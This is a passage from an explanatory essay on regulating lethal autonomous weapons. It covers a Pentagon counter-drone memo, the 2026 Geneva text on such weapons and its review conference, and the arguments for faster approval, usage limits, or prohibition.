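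Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Recording the risk of waiting is reasonable, since a safety matrix leaves it out. But officials who have to explain every refusal and none of their approvals will feel pressure to approve. The corrected copy also drops a line about a government lawyer helping to coordinate a fielding review, and the Pentagon didn't immediately explain why.

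### What states agreed in Geneva

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva adopted a non-binding text on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also limits how long scattered mines may stay live. Its members agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

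Paragraph 25 describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the combination need not be fixed. One drone's camera might find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere confirm it and a third machine attack, and these roles could change during the battle. A legal reviewer may have to assess equipment that isn't a weapon, and a safety reviewer would have to look for shared causes of failure across the whole network.

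The text requires human control and judgement and restricts weapons that can't comply with the law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It is weaker on failure because the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. A month earlier, the draft had required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

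The text still contained some protection against failure. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats the following week that it included measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and that people must be able to understand the weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. He didn't mention deactivation, although the measures could include it. His summary appears in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

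The treaty's review conference met from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Reuters, as relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block a treaty.

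### When waiting costs lives

People who want faster approval can argue that soldiers die while a useful weapon waits for approval. Hegseth wrote in his memorandum, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions." A drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, which shows how much a better defence could matter, but there is no public evidence that a delayed approval contributed to their deaths.

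Suppose a counter-drone weapon would save two lives a month, and a three-month review would halve the number of people the weapon kills by accident. The illustrative table compares a fairly safe weapon with a dangerous one.

| Accidental deaths a month before review | Net lives lost by waiting three months | Lives saved each month afterwards | Time for the review to repay the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
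| 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.05 | 114 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 months |

The argument for speed therefore depends on the weapon working and being fairly safe before the review. That may be true of a familiar gun with a new mounting, but the review is supposed to find out whether it is true of new recognition software. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were already in service.

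### When limits might be enough

Directive 3000.09 reflects a different view, that rigorous testing and limits on use can make the risk acceptable. Artillery shells can't receive a stop order either, but armies restrict where and when crews may fire them instead of banning them. A munition that hunts only tanks, for fifteen minutes, in an area without villages could well endanger fewer civilians than a barrage over the same ground. Russia told the Geneva meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that existing law already covers them, though it also wanted each state to decide its own forms of human control.

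This view depends on the limits holding when the link and navigation fail together, and on tests resembling combat closely enough to show that they do. An onboard counter can enforce a time limit without the link or navigation, but the weapon must know its position to stay within a boundary. Limits that the crew must enforce by procedure are weaker still, and MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures and training among the last measures to rely on. For the munition, the argument looks strong deep inside a large, empty search area and weak beside the village.

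### When no test may be enough

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and all autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may look much like one who is still fighting. The ICRC says it is hard to picture a realistic battle in which using an autonomous weapon against people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, where or when.

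The factual claim here is that no available sensor, test or limit can make the weapon's choices predictable enough in the conditions where soldiers would use it. The claim is plausible for attacks on people, because surrender depends on intention as well as appearance, and nobody could test the weapon against every form surrender takes. Evidence that software could reliably recognise surrender in smoke and under fire would weaken the claim, but success on a clear test range would not.

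The claim is weaker for tanks, and the ICRC accepts this. It proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because these are much less likely to be civilian when the weapon strikes. It contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A lorry could likewise return to civilian use while the munition is out of contact, and even perfect recognition software would not detect the change. A crew could follow the ICRC's restriction by taking lorries off the target list before launch, but this would let some military supplies through. The software could also still mistake a tractor for a tank.
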